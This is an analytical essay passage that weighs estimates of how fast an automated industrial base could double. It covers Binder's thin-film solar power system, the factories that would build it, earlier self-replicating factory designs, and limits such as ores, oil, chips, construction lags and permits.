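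The power line runs at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential. A higher voltage would allow thinner wires but require taller towers, and Binder found the total energy is lowest around this voltage. Building each kilometer of line takes 0.44 MJ per kilowatt carried, mostly for aluminum wire and steel towers.

The table shows the energy embodied in a system that supplies one kilowatt day and night, 1,000 km from the panels. The split between the line and the other electrical equipment is approximate.

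| Part of the system | Embodied energy (MJ per kW) | Payback time (days) | Payback time at the thermodynamic minimum (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 154 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Cables and converters | 72 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Power line | 500 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Batteries | 174 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 900 | 10.4 | 3.4 |

The payback time of 10.4 days is about 80 times shorter than the 27 months estimated earlier for today's panels with lithium batteries, spare panels for winter and a line of the same length. Even if making every material took the minimum energy that physics allows, the payback time would fall only by another factor of three.

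The line accounts for more than half of the total, so the payback time depends heavily on distance. It is 4.3 days if the factories are next to the panels and 28 days if they are 3,000 km away. Over long distances, batteries at the panels save energy overall, because without them the line has to carry the midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much wire for the same average power and losses. At 1,000 km, the payback time without batteries is 12.3 days, about two days longer than with them.

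### Energy for the factories that build it

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the system could double in 7.2 days if its factories took no energy to build. Binder estimated a breakeven time for each step in making the power system, which is how long a plant must run before the energy that went into its products equals the energy embodied in the plant.

In one example, an aluminum smelting cell embodies 2,630 GJ and makes 810 tonnes of metal a year. That year's metal embodies about 62,000 GJ, so the cell takes 16 days to make metal that embodies as much energy as the cell does. If the industry doubles every two weeks, most of its cells are only a few weeks old, and the energy used to build them is comparable to the energy embodied in all the aluminum they have made.

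Suppose a step adds *a* days to the payback time of the power system, its plants have a breakeven time of *b* days, and the industry grows at a rate *r* per day. The plants embody *b* times the energy the step uses in a day. Expanding them at a rate *r* takes *rb* times that daily energy, so the step's contribution rises from *a* to *a*(1 + *rb*). Adding up all the steps gives a payback time of *A* + *Br*, where *A* is the sum of all the *a* values and *B* is the sum of all the products *ab*. The growth rate is one divided by the payback time, which means that

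*Ar* + *Br*² = 1.

| Step | Direct energy, *a* (days) | Breakeven time, *b* (days) | Contribution to *B* (days²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelting aluminum | 2.97 | 16 | 46 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 29 |
| Making power chips | 0.12 | 151 | 17 |
| Smelting and refining copper | 0.38 | 21 | 8 |
| All other steps | 6.6 | – | 54 |
| Total | 10.4 | – | 154 |

With *A* = 10.4 and *B* = 154, the growth rate is 0.054 per day and the system doubles in 13 days. The factories raise the payback time from 10.4 to 18.7 days. Power chips contribute far more to *B* than to *A* because chip factories contain a lot of equipment relative to the energy they use.

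Using the lag equation to account for the time needed to process materials and build the plants lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. In Binder's other versions, it ranges from about 9 days, for factories that sit beside the panels and run only in daylight, to 23 days, for a 1,000 km line without storage. Even if every shipment between two steps took 12 days, all the versions would still double within about a month.

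The equation leaves out the extra factories needed to make equipment for the factories themselves. If these extra factories also have the average breakeven time of 15 days, counting every tier of them changes the equation to *r*(*A* + 15) = 1, and the doubling time without lags rises from 13 days to about 17 or 18.

### How reliable are the plant designs?

Nobody has built plants like these. Binder used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate the lightest plant that could do each job for a year and how long it would take to build. The parts list for the aluminum cell includes the steel shell, carbon blocks, lining and foundation, but no building, cranes or fume-cleaning equipment.

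As a check, Binder compared the breakeven times with those of similar American industries, using the 2017 input-output tables. For the ten steps that contribute most to *B*, most industry figures are between one and six times as long. The industry figure for aluminum, for example, is 38 days instead of 16. Trucking has by far the largest gap, at 732 days instead of 38, because today's trucks spend much of their time parked.

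Binder found that the power system would double in 32 days, before accounting for lags, if it used today's factories throughout. This figure is more useful than 13 days for anyone who doubts the AI model's plant designs. But like Binder's earlier results, it relies on the depreciated value of American capital. Jiang and colleagues found a two- to threefold gap for machines. If the factories also embody two to three times as much energy as those values imply, the growth equation gives a doubling time of roughly 44 to 53 days.

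The AI model's building times are more optimistic, at two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for the hottest furnaces, whose linings crack if they heat up too quickly. If every plant took six months to build instead, the energy-limited doubling time with Binder's light plants would rise from 16 days to about 33.

### Checking the materials

Several of Binder's energy figures look low next to published values. The converters contain 4 grams of silicon switching devices per square meter of panel. Binder puts the energy needed to make these devices at 66 MJ/kg, and the thermodynamic minimum at 8 MJ/kg. But making silicon from quartz takes at least 30 MJ/kg, and a single crystal of silicon takes about 390 MJ/kg before it is made into chips. Binder's figures make sense only if most of the 4 grams is packaging.

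At 2,000 MJ/kg, about a quarter of the earlier figure for a packaged memory chip, the devices would add about two days to the payback time of the panels alone. The full system needs about 50% more panels to make up for losses in the batteries and the line, so its payback time would increase by 3.4 days. If the 4 grams were all finished silicon, the earlier estimate for power transistors implies almost 10,000 MJ/kg, which would add 17 days to the full system's payback time. The devices are very unlikely to contain that much silicon, because a square centimeter of power transistor can switch many kilowatts and a square meter of panel produces only about 250 watts in full sun.

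The table shows the effect of this and other changes on the 10.4-day payback time.

| Change to the design | Days added to the payback time |
|---|---|
| Power chips take 2,000 MJ/kg instead of 66 | 3.4 |
| Steel takes 27 MJ/kg instead of 12 or 13 | 2.8 |
| Plastics take 80 MJ/kg instead of 28 | 1.5 |
| Moisture barriers take 2,000 MJ/kg instead of 200 | 4.7 |
| Panels are 15 percent efficient instead of 25 | about 1 |
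| 30 percent more panels for winter | 0.8 |
| Simpler battery catalysts | 0.2 |
| Lithium batteries instead of iron-air | about 115 |

Binder's figure for steel is close to the earlier estimate for hydrogen steelmaking, while 27 MJ/kg is for today's coal route. The figure for plastics is lower than the heating value of the oil or gas that becomes the plastic, so it evidently excludes the energy in that feedstock. This is reasonable while oil and gas are available, but not for a base that has to make plastic from carbon dioxide and water.

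The moisture barriers are harder to judge. Gutowski and Sekulic found that thin-film deposition is among the slow processes that use the most energy per kilogram. Binder assumes a fast, mature method, and the 2,000 MJ/kg in the table is only a test of what happens if that assumption is wrong by a factor of ten.

Together, all the changes except lithium batteries would add about 15 days to the payback time, raising it to 25 days. With Binder's factories and no lags, the system would then double in about three weeks, or four if chip factories also embodied proportionally more energy. None of these errors is large enough to raise the doubling time to years.

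Lithium batteries would make a much bigger difference, because enough of them to last the night would embody about 10 GJ per kilowatt, more than ten times as much as the rest of the system. But if iron-air batteries didn't work, the base could instead go without storage and run its factories only in daylight. Binder's design without storage still doubles in 23 days, even though it needs more factories because they stand idle at night.

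### Short lifetimes and scarce elements

Perovskites degrade in moisture, heat and strong light, and nobody has yet deployed Binder's kind of two-layer film on a large scale. The catalyst that helps the batteries react with oxygen has run for only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design requires it to last a year.

A fast-growing system can tolerate short lifetimes. If everything in it, including the factories, lasted only 60 days, the doubling time without lags would rise from 13 days to about 13.6, because few parts would be that old at any one time. A 30-day lifetime would raise it to about 20 days. Fast growth also weakens the objection about windstorms, because a storm that destroyed half the panels would set the system back by at most one doubling, though frequent storms would be a serious problem.

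Durability matters more once growth stops, since the owners would have to replace the whole system every year. At a payback time of 10.4 days, replacing it would take only about 3 percent of its output, plus the energy to replace factories.

The perovskite layers also contain cesium and iodine. According to Binder's figures, known cesium reserves would be enough for about 60 terawatts (60 billion kilowatts) of average power, and iodine reserves for about 70 terawatts. The world now uses about 14 terawatts of delivered energy, so the system could grow to about four times that before cesium ran short. Seawater contains vastly more iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and other perovskites may work without cesium. Tin reserves would be enough for about 480 terawatts and copper reserves for about 1,100 terawatts, which would require covering almost a fifth of the world's land with panels.

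These shortages limit how large the system can get more than how fast it can grow. But a system that doubles every 16 days would quadruple in about a month, so it could reach those limits soon after it became as large as today's energy supply. Mining would also have to grow as fast as panel production.

### The rest of the industrial base

Binder's doubling times apply to a power system and the factories that build it. A complete industrial base must also make trucks, robots, chips and machine tools, and the earlier estimate for today's technology included 34.5 GJ per kilowatt for machinery, structures and robots. If only the power supply changes, from 70 GJ per kilowatt to 0.9, the total falls from 104.5 to 35.4 GJ per kilowatt. With the same reinvested share and rate of wear, the doubling time falls from 3.1 years to about 11 months.

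This improvement is much smaller than the 80-fold reduction in the power system's payback time. Even if the whole base reinvested all its energy, it could double in a month only if everything outside the power supply embodied about 2.8 GJ per kilowatt, a twelfth of the earlier estimate.

The factories in Binder's calculation embody only about 0.7 GJ per kilowatt, partly because most of them refine and process materials. Smelters use a lot of power for the amount of equipment they have, so they break even quickly. By Binder's figures for today's industries, chip factories take 235 days to break even and trucks about two years. An industry made up mostly of smelters and film factories could therefore double much faster than one that also had to make all its own trucks and chips.

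Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with the power system but is less sure about complex machinery, which has longer supply chains and is harder to analyze from basic physics. To cut the doubling time from months to weeks, engineers would also have to redesign most of the other equipment, or at least use it far more intensively.

### Earlier designs for self-copying factories

Engineers had designed self-copying factories long before these estimates, but they treated energy differently. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 1980 NASA summer study that included a design for such a factory on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would mine lunar soil, extract the elements it needed, make parts and assemble them to expand the factory. A roof of solar cells would supply the power.

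The team's design procedure included checking whether the power plant could supply energy fast enough to copy the factory in the time allowed. If it could not, the designers would add power equipment, allow more time or change the machines. As Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team assumed that copying would take one year and derived a power requirement of 1.7 megawatts from that, rather than calculating the copying time from the energy budget.

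The 1.7-megawatt figure was very uncertain. Freitas and Zachary (1981) give a range of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts and describe one year as a "trial replication time". Running at 1.7 megawatts for a year takes about 540 MJ for each kilogram of factory, more than three times the central estimate for a humanoid robot. The full power range gives 150 to 3,600 MJ/kg.

According to the study's appendix *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, the solar roof would weigh 22 tons. If it took as much energy per kilogram to make as the rest of the factory, it would generate that much energy in about 80 days of operation. A larger roof could therefore have supplied enough energy for the factory to copy itself in well under a year, if its other machines could work that fast. Night was a bigger obstacle, because it lasts two weeks on the Moon and the basic design had no energy storage, so a year of work would take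 two calendar years.

Freitas and Zachary also calculated how much faster the factory would grow if all its machines worked together on each new unit. If every unit built its own copy, there would be 512 units after ten years, including a year to set up the first. If the units worked together, output could reach about a million tons a year, equivalent to roughly 10,000 units, because each new unit would start helping sooner. In the long run, this shortens the doubling time from one year to 0.69 years, the same factor as in the growth formula.

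The choice of materials also affected the energy budget. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated that a factory made of 18 elements would have to process 45 kg of lunar soil for each kilogram of new equipment. With the mix of 84 elements that American industry used, it would need almost 3,000 kg, for the same reason that copper from poor ore takes so much energy. Importing the scarcest tenth of its materials from Earth would cut the soil needed to between 2 and 14 kg.

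In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt applied the same logic to a system designed for a desert on Earth. Their small robots, called auxons, would scrape up topsoil, separate it into its ten most common elements in electric furnaces at up to 2,300 °C, and use them to make solar panels and more robots. By Freitas and Merkle's account, the robots would double in number every three to six months. Relying on rarer elements would have forced them to process much more dirt than they used, raising their energy needs and slowing their growth. But Lackner and Wendt did not specify what the robots would be made of, so it's unclear whether ten elements would be enough.

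A chart in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares these designs and suggests that copying time rises with roughly the fourth root of mass. The auxon system, at about 20 kg, would take around 140 days to copy itself, the lunar factory would take one year, and a 443-ton space probe from an earlier Freitas design would take 54 years. The chart is weak evidence for a general rule, because none of these machines exists and the lunar factory's one-year figure was an assumption.

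## Whether energy, construction time, materials or know-how sets the pace

The doubling times so far depend mainly on energy, but an industry could also run short of buildings, machines, ore, chips or skill. The table shows how much longer doubling takes when each of these limits is added separately to the same model, which uses the American input-output tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The starting case is an economy that burns fossil fuels, runs its factories around the clock, replaces workers with robots and computers at their estimated cost, and can use new capital immediately.

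| Change to the model | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need 20 times as much capital | 0.92 |
| Structures start work half a year late, equipment five weeks late | 1.05 |
| Oil and gas wells need five times as much capital | 1.19 |
| Structures start work two years late, equipment half a year late | 1.51 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 1.51 |
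| Oil and gas wells need ten times as much capital | 1.69 |
| All power comes from solar plants with four-hour batteries, at 2023 costs | 1.87 |
| The economy starts with today's mix of industries | about 4 at first, then about 2 |

The last row comes from a coarser version of the model, measures growth by energy output, and includes construction lags of a few months. It shows the longest delay in the table, but that delay is temporary. The switch to solar power has the largest effect of the changes that slow growth permanently.

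### Construction and commissioning

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though almost a year passed between the groundbreaking in January 2019 and the first deliveries that December. Most factories take one to two years, and specialized equipment can take more than a year to arrive. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish most structures in three to six months, which would make the average lag about half that.

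Some steps are hard to speed up however many robots are available. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, although builders can load it earlier and factories can cure precast parts in days. Furnace linings have to heat up slowly, which adds one to two weeks even in Binder's fast plant designs. A wafer takes around three months to pass through an advanced chip production line, so engineers who change a step to reduce defects may wait months to test the finished chips.

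How much these delays matter depends on how long they are compared with the doubling time. Binder distinguishes two regimes, and the earlier lag equation reproduces both.

| Payback time | Average lag | Doubling time (years) | With half the payback time | With half the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 month | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1 year | 2 years | 1.63 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 10 days | 6 months | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

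In the first row, energy sets the pace, and halving the payback time almost halves the doubling time. In the last row, the lag sets the pace, and growth depends roughly on the logarithm of the payback time. Cutting the payback time from ten days to one would therefore reduce the doubling time only from 59 days to 33.

Energy limits the growth of a base that runs on today's solar panels, because its energy payback time is more than three years. A base using Binder's thin-film power system would come closer to being limited by construction time if its factories took as long to build as today's.

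Nuclear plants embody little energy but take years to build. Suppose a reactor takes six years, so that the base uses the energy to build it on average three years before it starts. The nuclear-powered base from the earlier estimate would then double in about 1.5 years instead of one. Binder chose solar power for the redesigned system partly for this reason, even though the minimum payback times for nuclear and fossil power are also days to weeks.

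### Starting from today's economy

Investors who knew how to build fully automated factories would at first own almost none. Suppose they divert a share *s* of the existing economy's output into such factories each year. The factories need *b* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, reinvest everything they make, and would grow at a rate *g* on their own. Their output then matches that of the existing economy after

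(1/*g*) ln(1 + *gb*/*s*) years.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a model of this kind to estimate that the economy would double in about five years if investors diverted 13 percent of American output, roughly the share that now goes into structures, equipment and housing. If they diverted only 0.1 percent, doubling would take about twelve years. The share matters so little because the factories soon make most of their own capital.

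This simple model ignores what the existing economy makes. The American economy produces plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools, and restaurants can't be converted into steelworks. Binder also modeled 71 industries separately, with a planner who chooses where to invest while keeping consumption at its current level. Machinery and metals double within months because both are small industries today and the planner can direct a lot of resources to them. Of the industries that matter most for growth, energy takes the longest to double because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital.

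Even with full reinvestment and factories running day and night, energy output takes 2.4 years to double if new capital works immediately and about four years with realistic lags. By then the economy makes mostly capital goods, and the next doubling takes about two years.

Reinvesting less slows growth, but not in proportion. With a half-year lag, an economy that reinvests half its output takes 4.3 years to double the first time and another 2.3 years to double again. If it reinvests at most 30 percent and the lag is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Raising the share above about 70 percent makes no difference, because the machinery and construction industries are already growing as fast as they can.

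Scrapping old capital would help little. American fixed assets are worth about $50 trillion, but most of the assets a fast-growing economy wouldn't need are houses, shops and hospitals, which people are using and which contain few parts useful to a factory. Binder found that dismantling them would save at most a few months, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of their value.

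The model probably overestimates the speed of the transition in some ways and underestimates it in others. Its planner knows the best investment at every moment and so will do better than real investors, who may also need time to learn automated construction. But the economy may already have shifted toward robots and capital goods before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition.

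The four-year estimate is also based on today's mostly fossil power supply. If the world makes about 600 gigawatts of solar panels a year, and they average a fifth of their rated output, each year's panels supply 0.12 terawatts. Industry worldwide uses 5.4 terawatts, which would take 45 years to supply with solar panels at the current rate of production, or about five if production doubled every year.

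### Poorer ores and disappearing oil

Copper is the major metal for which declining ore grades matter most. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital with today's designs would mean mining about 800 million tonnes more, as much as has been mined in all of history. The table shows Binder's estimates of the poorest ore that mines would have to use as the economy grows. The last column gives the energy needed to mine, grind and smelt that ore, calculated with the earlier formula.

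| Size of the economy | Ore grade | Mining capital per tonne of copper | Energy (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 | 37 |
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 1.4 | 45 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 | 61 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 | 93 |

These increases hardly slow growth, because mining is only about 1 percent of output, according to Binder. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed two to three times as much capital and iron mines 1.5 times as much, the doubling time would rise by little more than a week. Copper also accounts for less than 1 percent of the energy embodied in the world's capital, so even an energy requirement of 93 MJ/kg would add only about 1 percent to the total.

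Copper could become a problem sooner. Below a grade of about 0.1 percent, it no longer forms separate mineral grains that a mill can float out of the powdered rock. The atoms are scattered through ordinary silicate crystals, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy ten times today's size, little more than three doublings away, would be close to that threshold. New mines also commonly take more than a decade to go from discovery to production, though much of that time goes to exploration, permits and financing, which an automated industry might shorten.

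Replacing copper with aluminum makes this less serious. An aluminum cable that carries the same current as a copper one is thicker but weighs half as much. Half a kilogram of aluminum embodies about 40 MJ, almost the same as the kilogram of copper it replaces. Aluminum motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which would matter more in a robot's joints than in a factory.

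Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace. Those that have to work at high temperatures contain 2 to 4 percent dysprosium, or roughly 70 to 160 grams in a humanoid with 3.5 to 4 kg of them. Dysprosium is a small part of any rare-earth ore, and Binder estimates that miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare-earth material for each tonne of dysprosium. For 100 million robots, that would take between one and four years of current world rare-earth production. Motors can use ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size.

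Oil is the resource most likely to run short early. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain, and Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion, including the fuel burned during the doubling. At that rate, the oil would run out when the economy was around three times its present size, somewhat short of the fourfold growth Binder mentions elsewhere. If the whole world followed the American timetable, it would run out within about six years.

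Natural gas would become a constraint only when the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal later still. Factories can make liquid fuel from both, so an oil shortage would not halt growth on its own. It would push the economy toward electricity sooner, and growth would then be limited much more by the time solar panels take to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

### Chips and other complex machinery

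The sharpest dispute over Binder's calculation is about chips. One reader thought it might be hard to double advanced chip production every year with today's technology, which could make chips the main bottleneck for physical capital. Binder replied that chipmaking requires only a small share of an automated economy's capital, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by building more capacity in advance. The reader doubted that money could expand such a complex industry quickly enough, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after a few doublings, if not at first. Their disagreement was limited, since the reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion and Binder admitted not having studied chips in detail.

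Binder's reply is convincing for annual doubling but not for much faster growth, and Binder is also less sure that chips and other complex machinery could keep up at those speeds. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. If the economy doubled every year, chipmakers would have to start building now for four times today's demand. This would be expensive but possible, because chips are a small part of the total. If the economy doubled every six months, they would have to build for 16 times today's demand, and if it doubled every month, for about 17 million times. At that speed, the industry would need a much quicker way to make chips, or machines that used hardly any.

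Because of the long lead time, an automated industry would also depend on factories that already exist or are under construction for the first two years or so. Those factories might make enough chips for robot bodies. The humanoid in the earlier example contains 79 square centimeters of silicon, so the 15 million wafers that TSMC made in a year have enough area for about 100 million robots. Most of these chips could also come from older production lines, which don't need the scarcest lithography machines.

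The data centers that run the AI are a bigger uncertainty. If matching a human worker took a thousand times as much computing as Binder assumes, the need for more chips could severely slow growth. Data centers also take years to build. Epoch AI notes that Meta's planned data center of more than 1.5 gigawatts has a lead time of four to five years, although a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas was due to take only about two.

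Skilled workers are also scarce. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that this shortage will limit how fast chipmaking can grow over the next decade, though they still consider a large expansion plausible. Full automation would remove part of this limit. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* accepts that AI could do the engineering work in a chip factory 100 to 1,000 times faster. The physical work of making lithography machines, installing them and running test wafers would remain, and better engineers could reduce it but not eliminate it.

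### Organizations, permits and unfinished automation

Machines may spread more slowly than factories could make them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in AI itself, will limit how fast AI transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They take such a bottleneck as a starting point and ask whether people could make the trials faster.

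Companies that already use AI heavily provide some early evidence for their view. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports executives' accounts of teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive. The result has been political infighting and confusion over how to coordinate work, rather than a company-wide boom. These are anecdotes about offices, and a factory without people would have fewer departments that could come into conflict.

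Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it, because if one country banned the robots, another would build them and become far richer. Binder also argues that incomplete automation would limit growth less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This assumes that those workers could learn the remaining task, which is doubtful if the task is fixing lithography machines.

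Organizational delays limit the pace of doubling only if they recur. If companies take five years to learn how to use automated factories, growth starts five years later but is just as fast. If every new plant waits two years for a permit after builders have made its equipment, the delay acts like a construction lag. An industry with a payback time of one year would then double every 1.6 years instead of every eight months. With a payback time of ten days, its doubling time would rise from a week to more than five months. Recurring delays would cancel most of the benefit of redesigned power systems, though builders could avoid part of the delay by getting permits before making the equipment.

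### Would smaller machines be faster?

All these estimates are for machines of ordinary size. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an essay by an engineer, proposes an automated machine shop that would fit in a shed one meter on each side, weigh 50 kg and make a copy of itself in five weeks.

The estimate starts from a machinist who, working alone, would need about a year to make all the tools in a machine shop. If every tool is a fifth of normal size and its parts move at the same speed, each movement covers a fifth of the distance and takes a fifth of the time. Working day and night makes the shop four times as fast again, but the robot is clumsier than a person, so the engineer doubles the time:

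1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year, or about five weeks.

The engineer suggests copying the shop at this size as many times as possible and making larger machines only at the end. The basic idea is sound for cutting, drilling and assembly, but the one-year figure is rough. It comes from asking one machinist and from the price of machine tools, assuming that almost all of that price is labor.

Several things don't shrink well. Small electric motors have to be larger relative to the rest of the machine, and small ovens lose heat faster for their size. The engineer guesses that a steel mill needs to melt around a cubic meter at a time, or the metal cools too quickly. The shop also needs a one-kilogram "starter pack" from outside, containing electronics and other parts it can't make, so it doesn't avoid the chip problem.

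Energy is a bigger obstacle. The shed draws three kilowatts, or about 9 GJ over five weeks, and its steel embodies another 1.6 GJ. By the earlier estimates, building enough of today's solar panels, batteries and power lines to supply three steady kilowatts takes about 210 GJ, some 20 times that total. A self-sufficient version could therefore double only every 1.6 years. The engineer proposes building wind turbines instead. With turbines like today's and no storage, doubling would take at least about eight months. Only Binder's thin-film power system would bring that minimum down to around five weeks. Small machines would therefore relieve a shortage of machinery but make the power supply matter more.

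### Which limit comes first

The table leaves out permits, politics and slow adoption because nobody has measured how much they would delay an automated industry. The redesigned power system has two rows because it could double much faster than the machines it would run.

| Condition | Limit that probably binds first | Years per doubling | How firmly this is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil-fueled start from today's economy | Too little machinery and construction capacity, then oil | About 4, then about 2 | The shortage of capital goods is well established; the timing comes from one model with an ideal planner |
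| Solar base with today's panels | Energy to build the power supply | 1.4 to 3.1 | Two largely separate methods agree on the limit; the range depends on storage and on how hard machines work |
| Redesigned solar, power system only | Energy if builders finish plants in weeks, construction time if they take many months | 0.04 to 0.15 | Weakly; nobody has built the panels or the plants |
| Redesigned solar with a full industrial base | Energy to make machinery and structures; if these became much lighter, probably chips and construction time | About 0.9, or 1.2 with a six-month lag | Weakly for the energy limit; the role of chips is mostly conjecture |
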